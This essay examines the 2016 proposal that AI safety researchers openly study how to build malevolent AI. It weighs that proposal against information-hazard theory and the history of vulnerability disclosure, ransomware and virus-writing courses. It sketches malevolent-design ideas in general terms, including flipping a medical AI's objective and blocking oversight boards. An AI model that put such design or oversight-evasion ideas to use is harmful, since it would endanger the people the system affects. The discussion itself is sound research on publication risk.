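# Whether researchers should openly study how to build malevolent AI

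## The question and the ideas it depends on

In *Unethical Research* (2016), Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy proposed that AI safety researchers, who try to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, should openly study how someone could build a harmful AI on purpose. They modelled this on computer security, where researchers publish attacks on software as well as defences. The objection is that attackers can learn anything from this work that defenders can.

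### Malevolent AI

A malevolent AI is an AI system that someone has deliberately designed to do harm. The definition depends on where the harm came from, not on its size or the system's outward behaviour. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) includes two cases that show the difference. In one, a hacker reverses a sign in the function that a medical AI tries to maximise, so the system works to increase cancer cases instead of finding a cure. In the other, a cosmic ray strikes a chip and flips the one bit on which a system's friendliness depends. Patients might suffer equally in both cases, but only the first system is a malevolent AI, because the second became harmful by accident.

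Yampolskiy sorted the causes of dangerous AI into deliberate acts, design mistakes, influences from the system's surroundings, and changes a system makes to itself, and classified each by whether it occurred before or after the system went into use. Most of fiction's famous evil robots fall outside the deliberate category. Kelsey Atherton, in Popular Science's *Researchers Try To Preemptively Imagine The Worst Things A.I. Could Do*, observed that the Terminator and the Cylons of "Battlestar Galactica" come from builders with good intentions. Yampolskiy sometimes called a system "malevolent" even when a mistake had made it dangerous. Limiting the word to deliberate harm is more useful here because the remedies differ. Better testing helps a developer who wants a safe product, but it doesn't restrain one who wants the harm and who can, as Yampolskiy pointed out, deliberately include every kind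 of fault that others introduce by mistake.

It is not always clear which systems count as malevolent AI. Yampolskiy considered it an important problem to distinguish a malevolent AI from a somewhat more effective weapon, and he noted that two hostile societies might each regard the other's correctly working system as malevolent. Building a harmful system also differs from misusing an ordinary one. A fraudster who asks a general-purpose chatbot for a persuasive letter has misused AI but has not designed a malevolent one. If he retrains the chatbot to find and defraud victims by itself, he comes much closer to designing one.

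The broader division between malice and accident remains standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the risks of general-purpose AI, has separate chapters on malicious use and on malfunctions, and places the loss of human control over AI among the malfunctions. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, gathered risks from existing classifications into a database that by March 2026 held 1,725 entries from 74 documents. They coded 35% of the risks as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and the rest gave no clear indication. These percentages show how often writers have listed each kind of risk, not how likely it is. "Intentional" also covers more than malevolent design, because Slattery and colleagues applied it to any expected result of pursuing a goal, including a goal that an AI system pursues of its own accord.

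### Studying, building and publishing

Someone who takes up the 2016 proposal might study a harmful design on paper, build a working example, or publish either one. Each of these can be accepted or rejected separately, though people on both sides often argue as though they could not be.

Suppose a researcher at a bank works out on paper how a criminal could design an AI that phones elderly customers, wins their trust and persuades them to hand over their savings. She gives her notes to the bank's fraud team, which changes its checks on large transfers. She declines to put the notes online because fraudsters could use them against banks that have not changed their checks. She can consistently support studying a harmful design and oppose publishing it, and so far nobody has built anything. The fraud team might then ask her for a working version to try on informed volunteers, arguing that a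 threat on paper is easy to dismiss. She could agree to build it and still refuse to publish.

Each act also carries its own risk. A paper study can leak, and a working example can also escape from the laboratory or do damage during a test. Publication is very hard to reverse. An argument for one act may therefore give little support to another. Writing for general readers in The Conversation's *Fighting malevolent AI*, Yampolskiy compared his work to that of medical researchers, who learn how diseases arise and spread in order to fight them. The comparison is a fair defence of study, but studying how an infection spreads does not justify making a more dangerous strain, still less publishing the instructions.

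Pistono and Yampolskiy accepted limits on publication. They said they had left out design details that would be useful to wrongdoers, were not obvious and could not be fixed quickly, and they asked other researchers to publish solutions before releasing any problematic source code. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) similarly reports what researchers found when they tested the threat of AI-driven worms (programs that spread themselves from computer to computer), but withholds or generalises some operational details. Before publishing, the researchers informed several Canadian government bodies, whose advice shaped their plans for containing the work and controlling access to it. They also promised to release their test environment. They thus made different decisions about publishing their finding, their method and their tools.

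### Information hazards

The vocabulary for the risk of publishing comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that the spread of true information, or the prospect of its spread, will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes lies and errors, whose dangers Bostrom thought mostly obvious. Because it includes the prospect of spread, the bank researcher's notes may be an information hazard while they are still in her drawer. Bostrom added that even thinking about a danger can be harmful, because anyone who has a good idea will be tempted to share it.

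He distinguished several forms in which the hazard can travel, and the dispute over malevolent AI mostly concerns data, ideas and attention.

A data hazard comes from specific details. Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. The nearest equivalents in AI would be the code of a harmful system or the data used to train it.

An idea hazard is a risk that comes from sharing a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea that fission could power a bomb may be enough to guide a capable physicist. Showing that something is possible sometimes helps too, because a rival who knows a solution exists will look for one with more confidence. A researcher who shows that a harmful AI system works may therefore help others build one, even if every detail stays secret.

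An attention hazard comes from pointing to a potent possibility that is already public. It is the least intuitive of Bostrom's types and the most awkward for the 2016 proposal, because a paper can create one without containing anything new. Bostrom reasons that there are countless ways of doing harm, so an adversary must search through them for those that would serve his purpose, and discussion narrows that search. The more accurately defenders identify their own greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an enemy.

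An invented example shows how much a published list of dangers could help an attacker. Suppose there are 1,000 conceivable ways of attacking something, five of which would work, and an attacker tries them in random order. He needs about 167 attempts on average to find one that works. Now suppose a conference of defenders publishes a list of the 20 most worrying possibilities, which includes all five. An attacker who tries the items on the list in random order needs an average of 3.5 attempts, even though every item was already public. The defenders also gain from the list, because it shows them where to put their effort. Which side gains more depends on how quickly the defenders can block all five attacks, since the attacker needs only one.

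There is some historical evidence that attention hazards are real. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, by René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna of the Combating Terrorism Center's publication, reproduces a message of April 1999 in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, then a senior figure in al-Qaeda, discussed biological weapons. He wrote that his organisation "only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern about how easily people could make them. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, gave a different account, in which al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction followed a Japanese cult's nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The programme also failed, because al-Qaeda lacked the skill and the means. Its first scientist could not obtain the material he needed, and the group abandoned its laboratory after the invasion of Afghanistan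 in 2001.

Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, used that gap between wanting to do harm and being able to when they adapted Bostrom's types of hazard to machine learning. They asked which attackers each hazard helps. Attention hazards help people who had not realised that a new technology could serve their ends. Data hazards help people who have some technical ability but no access to first-rate researchers. They added the product hazard, which comes from finished software that a person can use for harm with almost no skill.

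They also saw that the remedies can conflict. A researcher worried about voice cloning, the artificial imitation of a particular person's speech, might avoid telling journalists how criminals could use it. This reduces the attention hazard, but telephone companies may not spend money on making fraudulent calls harder without some public alarm, which leaves the victims of the finished software unprotected. Leaving technical detail out of a paper reduces a data hazard but does little about an attention hazard, which doesn't depend on detail.

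Bostrom qualified his account in two ways that people who cite it do not always repeat. One is that clumsy suppression can backfire. An adversary who discovers an attempt to conceal an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it, and a banned book often attracts more readers than it would have otherwise. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir he considered rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

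Calling a paper an information hazard means that it could do harm, but Bostrom's typology cannot settle whether it should be published. He set out to catalogue the ways true information can do harm, and said expressly that he would not try to determine how common or serious those harms are, or how they compare with the benefits of information. In many cases, he thought, the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of information may be so large that people still invest too little in finding and spreading knowledge. He ended by sketching a case for steering research away from dangerous areas and a case for near-absolute freedom of inquiry, and did not choose between them.

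Researchers sometimes publish work that they consider potentially hazardous. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported that language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can enable people with little training in biology to match or exceed experts on certain computer-based tasks. The researchers called their report a potential attention hazard, citing Bostrom. They argued that concealment would hide a fast-changing risk from the people who must prepare for it, and they published aggregated results without operational instructions.

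### Terms from computer security

The 2016 proposal rests on an analogy with computer security, which has its own vocabulary for these choices. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets an attacker do something the system should not allow. This definition is close to the wording in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* by CERT/CC, an American centre that passes reports of such flaws from the people who find them to the companies that can fix them. A patch is a change to a program's code, here one that removes the flaw. A proof of concept is a working demonstration, built by researchers, that an attack is possible.

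Full disclosure means publishing a software flaw to everyone at once, usually with the proof of concept, whether or not a patch exists. The vendor, the company responsible for the software, typically gets less than a day's warning or none. Supporters reason that users deserve to know about defects in what they have bought, and that public knowledge lets them demand a repair.

Coordinated disclosure means first telling the people who can fix a security flaw, then telling the public after an agreed delay. The finder and the vendor negotiate a date and publish together, often leaving out some technical detail. If they cannot agree, the finder may publish everything anyway. CERT/CC regards coordination as the best balance between the public's right to know and the danger of exposing people to attack before they have a defence.

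Many people once called a version of this practice "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* explains why the centre prefers the newer name. Vendors think it irresponsible to publish a flaw before a patch exists, while finders think it irresponsible to leave the flaw unpatched for long, so the word "responsible" only restates their disagreement. The centre says the remaining disagreements tend to be about when to release a report, how much detail to include and who should receive it.

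Coordinated disclosure depends on having someone to notify, such as the vendor of a flawed program, who can write a patch. A general design for a malevolent AI may not exploit any particular product, in which case it is unclear whom to warn or what would count as a repair. Pistono and Yampolskiy followed the order of coordinated disclosure when they asked for solutions to appear before problematic code, but they addressed the request to the AI safety community at large and set no deadline.

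## What computer security had learned by 2016 from building and publishing attacks

The computer security field tried secrecy and then full disclosure before adopting coordinated disclosure. By 2016 researchers had also invented new kinds of attack and built working examples of them, work that more closely resembles the study of malevolent AI. Pistono and Yampolskiy's analogy draws on all of this experience, but some of it supports them much better than the rest.

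### From secrecy to deadlines

In the early years of computer networks, people who found a flaw told the vendor privately and waited. Schneier (2001) recalled in his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, that this worked badly. CERT/CC, founded in 1988, checked the reports it received and alerted the vendors, but it published nothing until a fix was ready, so vendors had no reason to hurry. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and many flaws stayed unfixed for years.

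Full disclosure grew out of that frustration. Researchers began to post flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, where customers and journalists could read them, and vendors rushed to release patches. Some researchers also posted an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. A writer for USENIX, an association of computing professionals, wrote that the exploit was there to "gently" prod the vendor.

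Attackers read the same lists. Marcus Ranum, who had founded an intrusion-detection software company, told a security conference in July 2000 that full disclosure was "creating armies and armies of script kiddies", according to ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws*. Script kiddies are people who break into computers with tools they could not have written themselves. Even some hackers shared the worry. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* describes a website, Anti.security.is, whose supporters wanted to stop the publication of new flaws and exploits to keep them from script kiddies.

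In October 2000 CERT/CC (2000) adopted a compromise under which it would publish the flaws reported to it after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed. It could shorten the delay if attackers were already using a flaw, and lengthen it if the repair required changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It would not distribute exploits, because in its experience they harmed far more people than they helped. The centre explained that it would not simply wait for patches because, without a responsible route to publication, people who found flaws often felt they had to publish everything themselves to force the vendor to act. A deadline kept much of that pressure while giving the vendor a head start over attackers.

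The argument resumed a year later, after several destructive worms. Scott Culp managed the Microsoft team that responded to reports of security flaws. Culp (2001) pointed out in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* that five recent worms, including Code Red and Nimda, had exploited flaws for which researchers had published step-by-step instructions. The worms used the published techniques, and in some cases the same file names and exploit code.

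Culp also denied that the instructions had helped defenders. He argued that an administrator can install a patch without knowing how the flaw works, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. He said publication had not frightened users into protecting themselves either. Vendors had released patches long before the worms appeared, in some cases a year before, but few people had installed them.

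Schneier replied the following month. He pointed out that attackers have sometimes known about a flaw for months or years before a researcher publishes it, whereas Culp had assumed that the researcher was the first to find it. Schneier also thought that detail was necessary, because vendors dismiss vague reports. The researcher Niels Ferguson had recently found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video, but withheld his results for fear of prosecution under American copyright law. Intel called the break "theoretical" and maintained that the system was secure. A working demonstration makes a flaw much harder to dismiss and lets outsiders check whether a patch removes it.

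Culp and Schneier agreed on more than their language suggests. Culp wanted people to keep discussing flaws once a patch was ready, and Schneier wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice. Schneier considered it irresponsible, and possibly criminal, to distribute exploits that anyone could use. He also opposed publishing serious, hard-to-fix flaws in critical systems such as air traffic control.

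They still disagreed about demonstration code. Schneier regarded it as a normal part of research, while Culp called published exploit instructions "blueprints for building these weapons". Culp also objected to building some tools. If researchers could not restrict a testing tool to legitimate administrators, he thought it better not to make the tool than to release it and see it misused. Schneier answered that most tools have good and bad uses. When in doubt, he preferred to get them to the people who needed them, even if criminals got them too.

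Schneier also offered a way to compare the two policies, using a graph of the danger from one flaw over time that he called the window of exposure. The danger rises as more people learn of the flaw, and rises by orders of magnitude when someone writes an automatic tool, because the tool is easy to copy and takes no skill to use. It falls when the vendor issues a patch, though never to zero, since many people do not install it. The area under the curve represents the total harm. Secrecy is meant to keep the curve low, while publication is meant to bring it down sooner. The better policy therefore depends on how much publication increases attacks and how much it speeds up repairs, both of which researchers can measure.

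### What happened to attacks and repairs

The largest measurement of attacks came from two researchers at Symantec, an antivirus company. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) looked for zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that are not yet public. They used records from 11 million computers whose owners had allowed Symantec to log the program files they downloaded. The researchers searched these old logs for malicious files known to exploit flaws that had since become public. If a file appeared in the logs before the flaw it exploited was disclosed, they had found a zero-day attack.

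A study of 11 million computers identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, including 11 for which nobody had previously reported a zero-day attack. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public, and the longest lasted 30 months. Most were narrowly aimed, with 15 of the 18 flaws used against fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

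These results support both sides of the argument. Attackers had a private advantage of about ten months on average, which bears out Schneier's point that vendors and researchers are not always first. Culp's point that publication brings in many more attackers is consistent with the surge after disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras observed that supporters of full disclosure count on this surge to make vendors hurry.

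The size of the surge is less certain than the figure of 100,000 suggests. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and detections by antivirus software afterwards, which are different measures. They also had no comparison group of similar flaws that stayed secret, so some of these attacks might have spread anyway. Attackers already knew all 18 flaws, so the surge doesn't measure how often disclosure gives them something wholly new. Better evidence on that comes from the flaws that attackers began to exploit only after disclosure. They exploited 42% of these within 30 days, which suggests that criminals were following the announcements closely.

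An earlier study did have a comparison group. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) analysed traffic to 14 honeypots, decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact, during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. They counted attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws, some still secret, some published without a patch and some patched. They estimated how attacks changed when a flaw moved from one state to another, first by comparing changes over time between the groups, and then with a regression that allowed for lasting differences between individual flaws.

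| Event | Change in attacks per computer per day, comparing groups | Change in attacks per computer per day, regression |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a secret flaw without a patch | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| Patching a flaw that is already public | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| Publishing and patching a secret flaw together | +0.25 | +0.28 |

All the methods show that publishing a flaw attracts attacks, but their results differ on whether a later patch reduces them. When Arora and colleagues also allowed for the time since publication and patching, they found that a patch for a public flaw reduced attacks, while a patch for a secret flaw caused a spike that then faded. All these estimates are imprecise because only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. Honeypots also cannot measure how much damage an attack would have done, and they miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

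The study found that when a flaw became public together with its patch, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. Arora and colleagues inferred that patches give attackers new information. A patch shows where the flaw was, so even careful coordinated disclosure can help attackers write exploits against everyone who has not yet installed the patch.

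Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and two colleagues studied repairs in a companion study in 2005, using records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, a database of flaws. According to a later summary by Arora and colleagues, early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner, and vendors responded faster to flaws disclosed by CERT/CC. Telang and Sunil Wattal found that software companies lost market value when flaws in their products became public, which is a likely reason for vendors to care. In a 2004 theoretical analysis, Arora, Telang and Hao Xu concluded that a well-chosen disclosure deadline could push vendors to deliver patches in time, and that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure was the best policy. Their result supports the kind of policy that CERT/CC had adopted four years earlier.

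Some researchers doubted that disclosure was justified even if it led to faster patching. In 2004 Eric Rescorla argued that finding flaws did little to improve overall software quality, so the benefits of disclosure did not outweigh the attacks it encouraged. Bilge and Dumitras noted that Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter later found better evidence of improvement.

Later work suggested that how a vulnerability is disclosed affects the timing of attacks more than their number. In a comparison summarised on *MIS 9003*, a Temple University course website, full disclosure brought the first attack sooner than more limited disclosure did and spread attacks across more of the target systems, but the total volume of attacks was the same. Earlier attacks are still worse for defenders if they come before most people have installed a patch.

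### Extortion by encryption

All of these studies deal with flaws that a vendor can repair. In a ransomware attack, attackers use software to make a victim's files unreadable and demand payment to restore them. Ransomware is a general method of attack, so it is a closer parallel to a design for malevolent AI.

Adam Young and Moti Yung described the modern form of the attack in 1996, long before it became common. *Cryptovirology* (Young and Yung, 2017) recounts how the work began. Young and Yung, one a former hacker and the other a cryptographer, were at Columbia University around 1995 when they asked how devastating the worst possible malicious program could be. They were inspired by the creature in the film *Alien* that clamps itself to a victim's face and cannot be removed without killing him. They wanted to know whether a computer virus could also be made more harmful to remove than to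 leave in place.

Criminals had already tried this kind of extortion. The AIDS Information Trojan scrambled the names of a victim's files and demanded a ransom, but it failed because the key that reversed the damage was inside the program, where an analyst could find it. Young and Yung realised that public-key cryptography would remove this weakness. It uses a pair of keys, one to lock information and another to unlock it. If the malicious program carries only the locking key, an expert can take the program apart without learning how to recover the files. Only the attacker has the unlocking key and can sell its use.

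Until then most people had thought of cryptography as purely protective. Young and Yung presented the attack at a major security conference and suggested that criminals would demand electronic money. They also recommended defences, chiefly diligent backups and searching computers for encryption code where it did not belong.

The warning had little effect. Some people who heard Young and Yung lecture accepted that the threat was real, but others insisted the attack was pointless or that no victim would ever pay. When the two published a book on the subject in 2004, an expert on computer viruses wrote that it was of "little practical use" to serious students of malicious software. In their experience, security companies were reluctant to describe the attack in detail or discuss countermeasures. By 2017 ransomware was a criminal industry worth an estimated $1 billion a year. Its victims included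 police stations and hospitals, one of which, Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center, had paid its attackers $17,000.

It is not clear whether the criminals learned the method from the paper. Young and Yung observed that the industry uses exactly the "business model" they had described, but they did not identify any criminal who had read their work. The resemblance is weak evidence of copying, because the attack follows fairly directly from the AIDS Information Trojan and public-key cryptography, both of which were already public. A programmer who knew why the Trojan had failed and understood modern encryption could have found the same solution.

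The long delay also makes direct copying less likely. Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga*, a history by the antivirus company, calls 2007 to 2010 the golden years of "blockers", a simpler form of extortion that does not encrypt files. If criminals had been following the academic literature, they might have moved to encryption sooner. But electronic money did not exist in 1996, so even criminals who followed the literature would have had trouble collecting payment. Independent discovery seems more likely, though a few early developers may have known the paper.

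Young and Yung placed more of the blame on news coverage. They described a spiral in which attacks produced news reports and the reports drew in more criminals, whose attacks produced more reports. If they were right, this was a large-scale attention hazard, and journalists contributed more to it than the researchers did. But a growing crime would attract more coverage even if the reports recruited no one, so the pattern alone cannot show how many criminals the reports recruited.

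They maintained that publication had given defenders a significant head start, and in a sense it had given them two decades. But by their own account, the people who could have used that time mostly ignored the warning. The case is therefore poor evidence either that publishing a harmful idea helps criminals or that it prepares defenders.

### Virus writing at the University of Calgary

Young and Yung's critics mostly thought their work was useless. In 2003 a course at a Canadian university provoked the stronger objection that building malicious software was wrong in itself. Fisher (2003) reported in *University of Calgary to Offer Virus-Writing Class* that students on the new course, "Computer Viruses and Malware", would learn by developing viruses, worms and Trojan horses (harmful programs disguised as useful ones). John Aycock, the computer scientist who devised the course, argued that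 a professional who wants to stop viruses must also be able to write one. Virus Bulletin quoted this view disapprovingly in *School without thought* (2003).

Most of the antivirus industry's public reaction was hostile. eWeek's *Virus Writing Course Stirs Controversy* reported a joint statement by two networks of antivirus professionals, who said that nobody needs to write a virus to understand how viruses work or how to prevent them. The internet already held plenty of viruses for students to study. Jan Hruska, chief executive of the antivirus company Sophos, told IT World Canada that 80,000 viruses already existed and that writing them took quite different skills from writing good antivirus software. He also told people who had written viruses not to apply to his company for a job.

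The university refused to drop the course, Times Higher Education reported in *PC virus course is 'likely to backfire'* (2003). The university said it wanted to prepare students for careers in security and perhaps help the industry make safer software. It also announced precautions, which Aycock and Ken Barker, who headed the computer science department, later described in detail in *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (2004).

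The course's designers began from the observation that no technical barrier can stop a student from writing a virus at home. About a tenth of the course therefore covered law and another tenth covered ethics, and students had to complete both before entering the laboratory. They also had to sign an agreement written by the university's lawyers. Students worked in pairs, and a computer would not operate until both partners had logged in, so misconduct would require an accomplice.

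The room had brick walls, one door, two cameras and no connection to any outside network. Aycock and Barker borrowed some of the rules from laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Students had to enter one at a time and leave their electronic devices behind a line of coloured tape on the floor, and Aycock made a point of giving up his own phone in front of them. The viruses ran inside a simulated computer. The host machines used a different operating system from the simulated one, to make it harder for any escaped code to spread. At the end of the course, the technical staff wiped the disks.

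Aycock and Barker reported no security problems during the first course, but they acknowledged gaps in their plans. If a virus had escaped, they could have investigated how, but they were not sure they could quickly reach the right people at antivirus companies. They also had no measure of how well the legal, ethical and social safeguards worked.

The critics reasonably argued that writing new viruses was redundant, since a student could learn a great deal about existing attacks by taking apart some of the tens of thousands of viruses already available. This argument is weaker for attacks that do not yet exist, because there is nothing to take apart. Researchers could have compared graduates to test whether writing viruses makes people better at stopping them, but in 2003 both sides relied on professional judgement.

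Two years later, the university extended its teaching to spam and spyware (software that secretly monitors its victims). Aycock again said that students needed to learn how such things are made and how they spread, according to Virus Bulletin's *University of Calgary teaches spam* (2005). This time some companies welcomed the idea. Steve Purdham, chief executive of SurfControl, said in EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course* that he would prefer to hire an engineer who already knew how spam worked. SurfControl was not among the companies that had objected in 2003, so his remark does not show that the earlier critics had changed their minds.

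### Hidden Tear

Utku Sen, a security researcher based in Turkey, also wanted to teach people about malicious software, but he put a working example on the internet, while the viruses at Calgary stayed in a locked room. In August 2015 he published the source code of Hidden Tear, a simple ransomware program, and later that year he published EDA2, a more capable successor.

Sen expected that criminals might take the Hidden Tear code. SecurityWeek reported that he had deliberately weakened its encryption so that victims' files could be recovered. The precaution worked at first. In November 2015 researchers found criminal ransomware that contained Hidden Tear code and broke its encryption. Softpedia's *EDA2 Open Source Ransomware Code Used in Real Life Attacks* recounted that in January 2016 Sen broke the encryption of another descendant, Cryptear.B, and its victims got their files back.

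EDA2 had a different safeguard, a hidden way into the software attackers use to control the operation. Sen planned to use it to retrieve the victims' keys. But when criminals turned EDA2 into a program called Magic, they ran their control software on a free web-hosting service. The service took the site down after a complaint, and the database of keys was lost with it. According to Tripwire's *Hidden Tear Project*, the criminals then joined a discussion on a security forum and offered to help all their victims recover their data for free if Sen took down his code and paid them three bitcoins. Sen abandoned both projects and withdrew the code.

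Other people had copied the code before Sen withdrew it, so it stayed in use. By early 2016 researchers at Kaspersky had counted more than two dozen criminal programs derived from Hidden Tear, according to a later report in SecurityWeek. In August 2016 Antazo, Gelera and colleagues, in *New Open Source Ransomware Based on Hidden Tear and EDA2*, described three new strains that had appeared within one or two weeks and seemed aimed at businesses. WatchGuard notes in *Hidden Tear* that attackers still use variants, some altered to remove the hidden way in. Sen has since apologised, according to WatchGuard's *EDA2*.

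Criminals used Sen's program, Hidden Tear, within about three months, whereas the method that Young and Yung described in their 1996 paper took many years to become common. This is partly because by 2015 ransomware was already profitable and criminals could collect payment in electronic money. With Hidden Tear, however, there is no doubt that criminals used the published work, because their programs contained Sen's code. They could have obtained ransomware elsewhere, but Sen made it cheaper and easier to acquire. It is much harder to find a benefit for defenders that would justify this, because ransomware was no longer a neglected threat and there was no vendor that the code could have pressured into fixing a flaw.

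### When publication helped defenders

Publication did the most good when someone could fix the problem but would not have without public pressure. Software vendors in the years before full disclosure were a good example. Ransomware was different, because no company could issue a patch against extortion. The main defence was regular backups, which each organisation had to adopt for itself, and a conference paper put very little pressure on any of them.

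Users also had to install a patch before attackers exploited the flaw. Late patching was still a problem, as it had been with the worms of 2001. In May 2017 the ransomware worm WannaCry locked more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries, and Young and Yung attributed its severity to people's failure to install a patch. Carelessness was only part of the reason. Bilge and Dumitras cited an estimate that a typical Windows user had to manage 14 separate update mechanisms, and a study suggesting that over 10% of security patches contained bugs of their own. Faster and more automatic updating makes publication safer, because it shortens the period in which attackers can exploit what a patch reveals.

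The effect of publishing an attack also depended on what attackers already knew. If they were secretly exploiting the flaw, publication ended their advantage and allowed everyone else to respond. If nobody had thought of the attack, publication might create the danger it warned about. A researcher often cannot tell which is the case. Bilge and Dumitras discovered 11 unsuspected zero-day attacks only by searching through years of old records, after the flaws had become public. Anyone who found one of those flaws while it was being secretly exploited, and assumed attackers did not know about it, would have been wrong.

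Finally, publication served defenders better when attackers still had to do work of their own to use what was published. CERT/CC refused to distribute exploits, and even Schneier, who defended demonstration code, opposed releasing tools that anyone could use. Sen's program was much closer to such a tool than to a description of a flaw, and the weaknesses he had planted in it protected victims only until criminals removed them or an accident made them useless. The Calgary course had already shown that people could build malicious software for teaching without releasing it to the public.

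## The 2016 case for studying malevolent design

Pistono and Yampolskiy concluded from computer security that people are safer when researchers publish attacks as well as defences. Pistono was an independent researcher who had written a popular book about automation and jobs. Yampolskiy was a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who had come to AI safety from computer security. They posted their paper online in May 2016 and presented it that July at a workshop on AI ethics in New York.

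### The argument

They made their case quickly, in the paper's introduction, and did not set it out formally. It amounts to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Computer security benefits when researchers publish attacks as well as defences.
2. AI safety researchers have published hundreds of papers on making machines safe, but nothing on how someone would design a malevolent one.
3. Many people and organisations may want a malevolent AI.
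4. People who are trying to prevent a malevolent AI need to know how someone would make one.

Conclusion: AI safety researchers should study malevolent designs and publish what they learn.

Pistono and Yampolskiy simply asserted the first premise. They credited the exchange of information between hackers and security experts with keeping computer security in balance, but they cited none of the studies of attacks and repairs published by then. Those studies support a weaker claim, because publishing vulnerabilities led to attacks as well as repairs.

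They hedged the second premise with "to our knowledge". The premise was roughly true of superintelligent machines, meaning machines far more capable than any human, but less true of harmful AI in general. They cite a 2010 work on lying machines whose subtitle includes the word "blueprint". Yampolskiy had also discussed sabotage and automated crime in his taxonomy six months earlier.

Pistono and Yampolskiy argued most extensively for the third premise. They reasoned that people will make harmful AI on purpose because people already write computer viruses on purpose. They also relied on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that an AI system can combine any level of intelligence with any goals. A dictator might therefore acquire a capable system and add his own goals. These arguments suggest that someone will probably try, but they give little indication of who would succeed. Al-Qaeda,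 for example, tried to develop biological weapons and failed.

Yampolskiy's taxonomy contains a further argument for taking malice seriously. He pointed out that when a system's maker wants it to be dangerous, sceptics cannot give their usual answer to warnings about AI, which is that the predicted dangers are side effects of particular designs and may never appear. They can still doubt that any system will be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Slattery and colleagues chose the taxonomy in 2024 as their starting point for classifying the causes of AI risk, partly because it was the fifth most cited of the papers they had found.

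On the fourth premise, Pistono and Yampolskiy said only that the information would be "of great value" to people trying to prevent a dangerous AI. The following month, Yampolskiy explained in his article for The Conversation that such research lets defenders profile likely perpetrators and anticipate their attacks, which gives them a chance to develop safety mechanisms. This is plausible, but he gave no example of a mechanism that such research had improved.

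The conclusion recommends both studying malevolent design and publishing the findings, but the premises support studying it more strongly. If many people want a malevolent AI and defenders know little about how those people would make one, defenders have good reason to study the question, but that reasoning doesn't require them to publish what they find. The case for publishing rests almost entirely on the first premise, for which Pistono and Yampolskiy offered no evidence.

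### Makers, oversight and secrecy

Pistono and Yampolskiy listed eleven kinds of people and organizations that might build malevolent AI. The more familiar ones are militaries, governments, corporations, criminal hackers and ordinary criminals who want a machine to take the blame. Others are villains who want to rule the world, doomsday cults, psychopaths who want a place in history, and depressed people who want an AI to kill them. The last two are people who deny that AI is risky and unethical AI safety researchers.

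Pistono and Yampolskiy included risk deniers, whom they described as people who ignore caution because they want to show that AI is harmless. This inclusion is odd because if such a person built a dangerous system, it would be dangerous by mistake and so would not count as a malevolent AI.

Pistono and Yampolskiy suggested that safety researchers might deliberately develop problematic AI to justify their funding and keep their jobs. Yet the paper encourages safety researchers to investigate problematic AI, and it gives outsiders no way to tell honest investigators from self-serving ones. In his June article, Yampolskiy cut the list to nine, dropping the villains and the depressed but keeping safety researchers like himself.

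Pistono and Yampolskiy noted that the safety literature already recommends many precautions for advanced AI projects, and wrote that "simply inverting the advice" would in many cases produce a dangerous system. If so, a paper about malevolent design adds little danger, because a wrongdoer can already learn a good deal from ordinary safety papers. But defenders have read those papers too. If a malevolent design is mostly safety advice in reverse, they already know most of what they need, and the lack of papers on malevolent design matters much less.

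The proposed research would be most useful where a malevolent designer needs more than inverted advice. Such cases may well exist. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017), which Yampolskiy co-wrote, cautioned that an AI system's ethical and unethical behaviours are not necessarily symmetrical. It added that a system can behave in ways nobody programmed or predicted, because rules that are ethical on their own combine badly. Pistono and Yampolskiy did not explore any case where inverted advice would be insufficient.

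"Unethical Research: How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence" gives some general principles. According to the paper, a developer is likely to produce a malevolent AI by connecting an untested system to the internet, giving it unlimited personal data, setting it goals without considering the side effects, or putting it in charge of critical infrastructure. The paper attributes these errors to ill-informed designers who mean no harm, so its advice, though sensible, is about accidents.

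They examined two conditions in more detail, the first of which was a lack of oversight. They imagined a board of experts that would review research proposals and identify those that might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to solve problems in any domain, and compared this with existing restrictions on human cloning and biochemical weapons. A group that wanted a malevolent AI would try to prevent such a board from being created. It might spread doubt about the danger, as others have done about climate change, or persuade a small country to stay out of a treaty that the major powers had signed.

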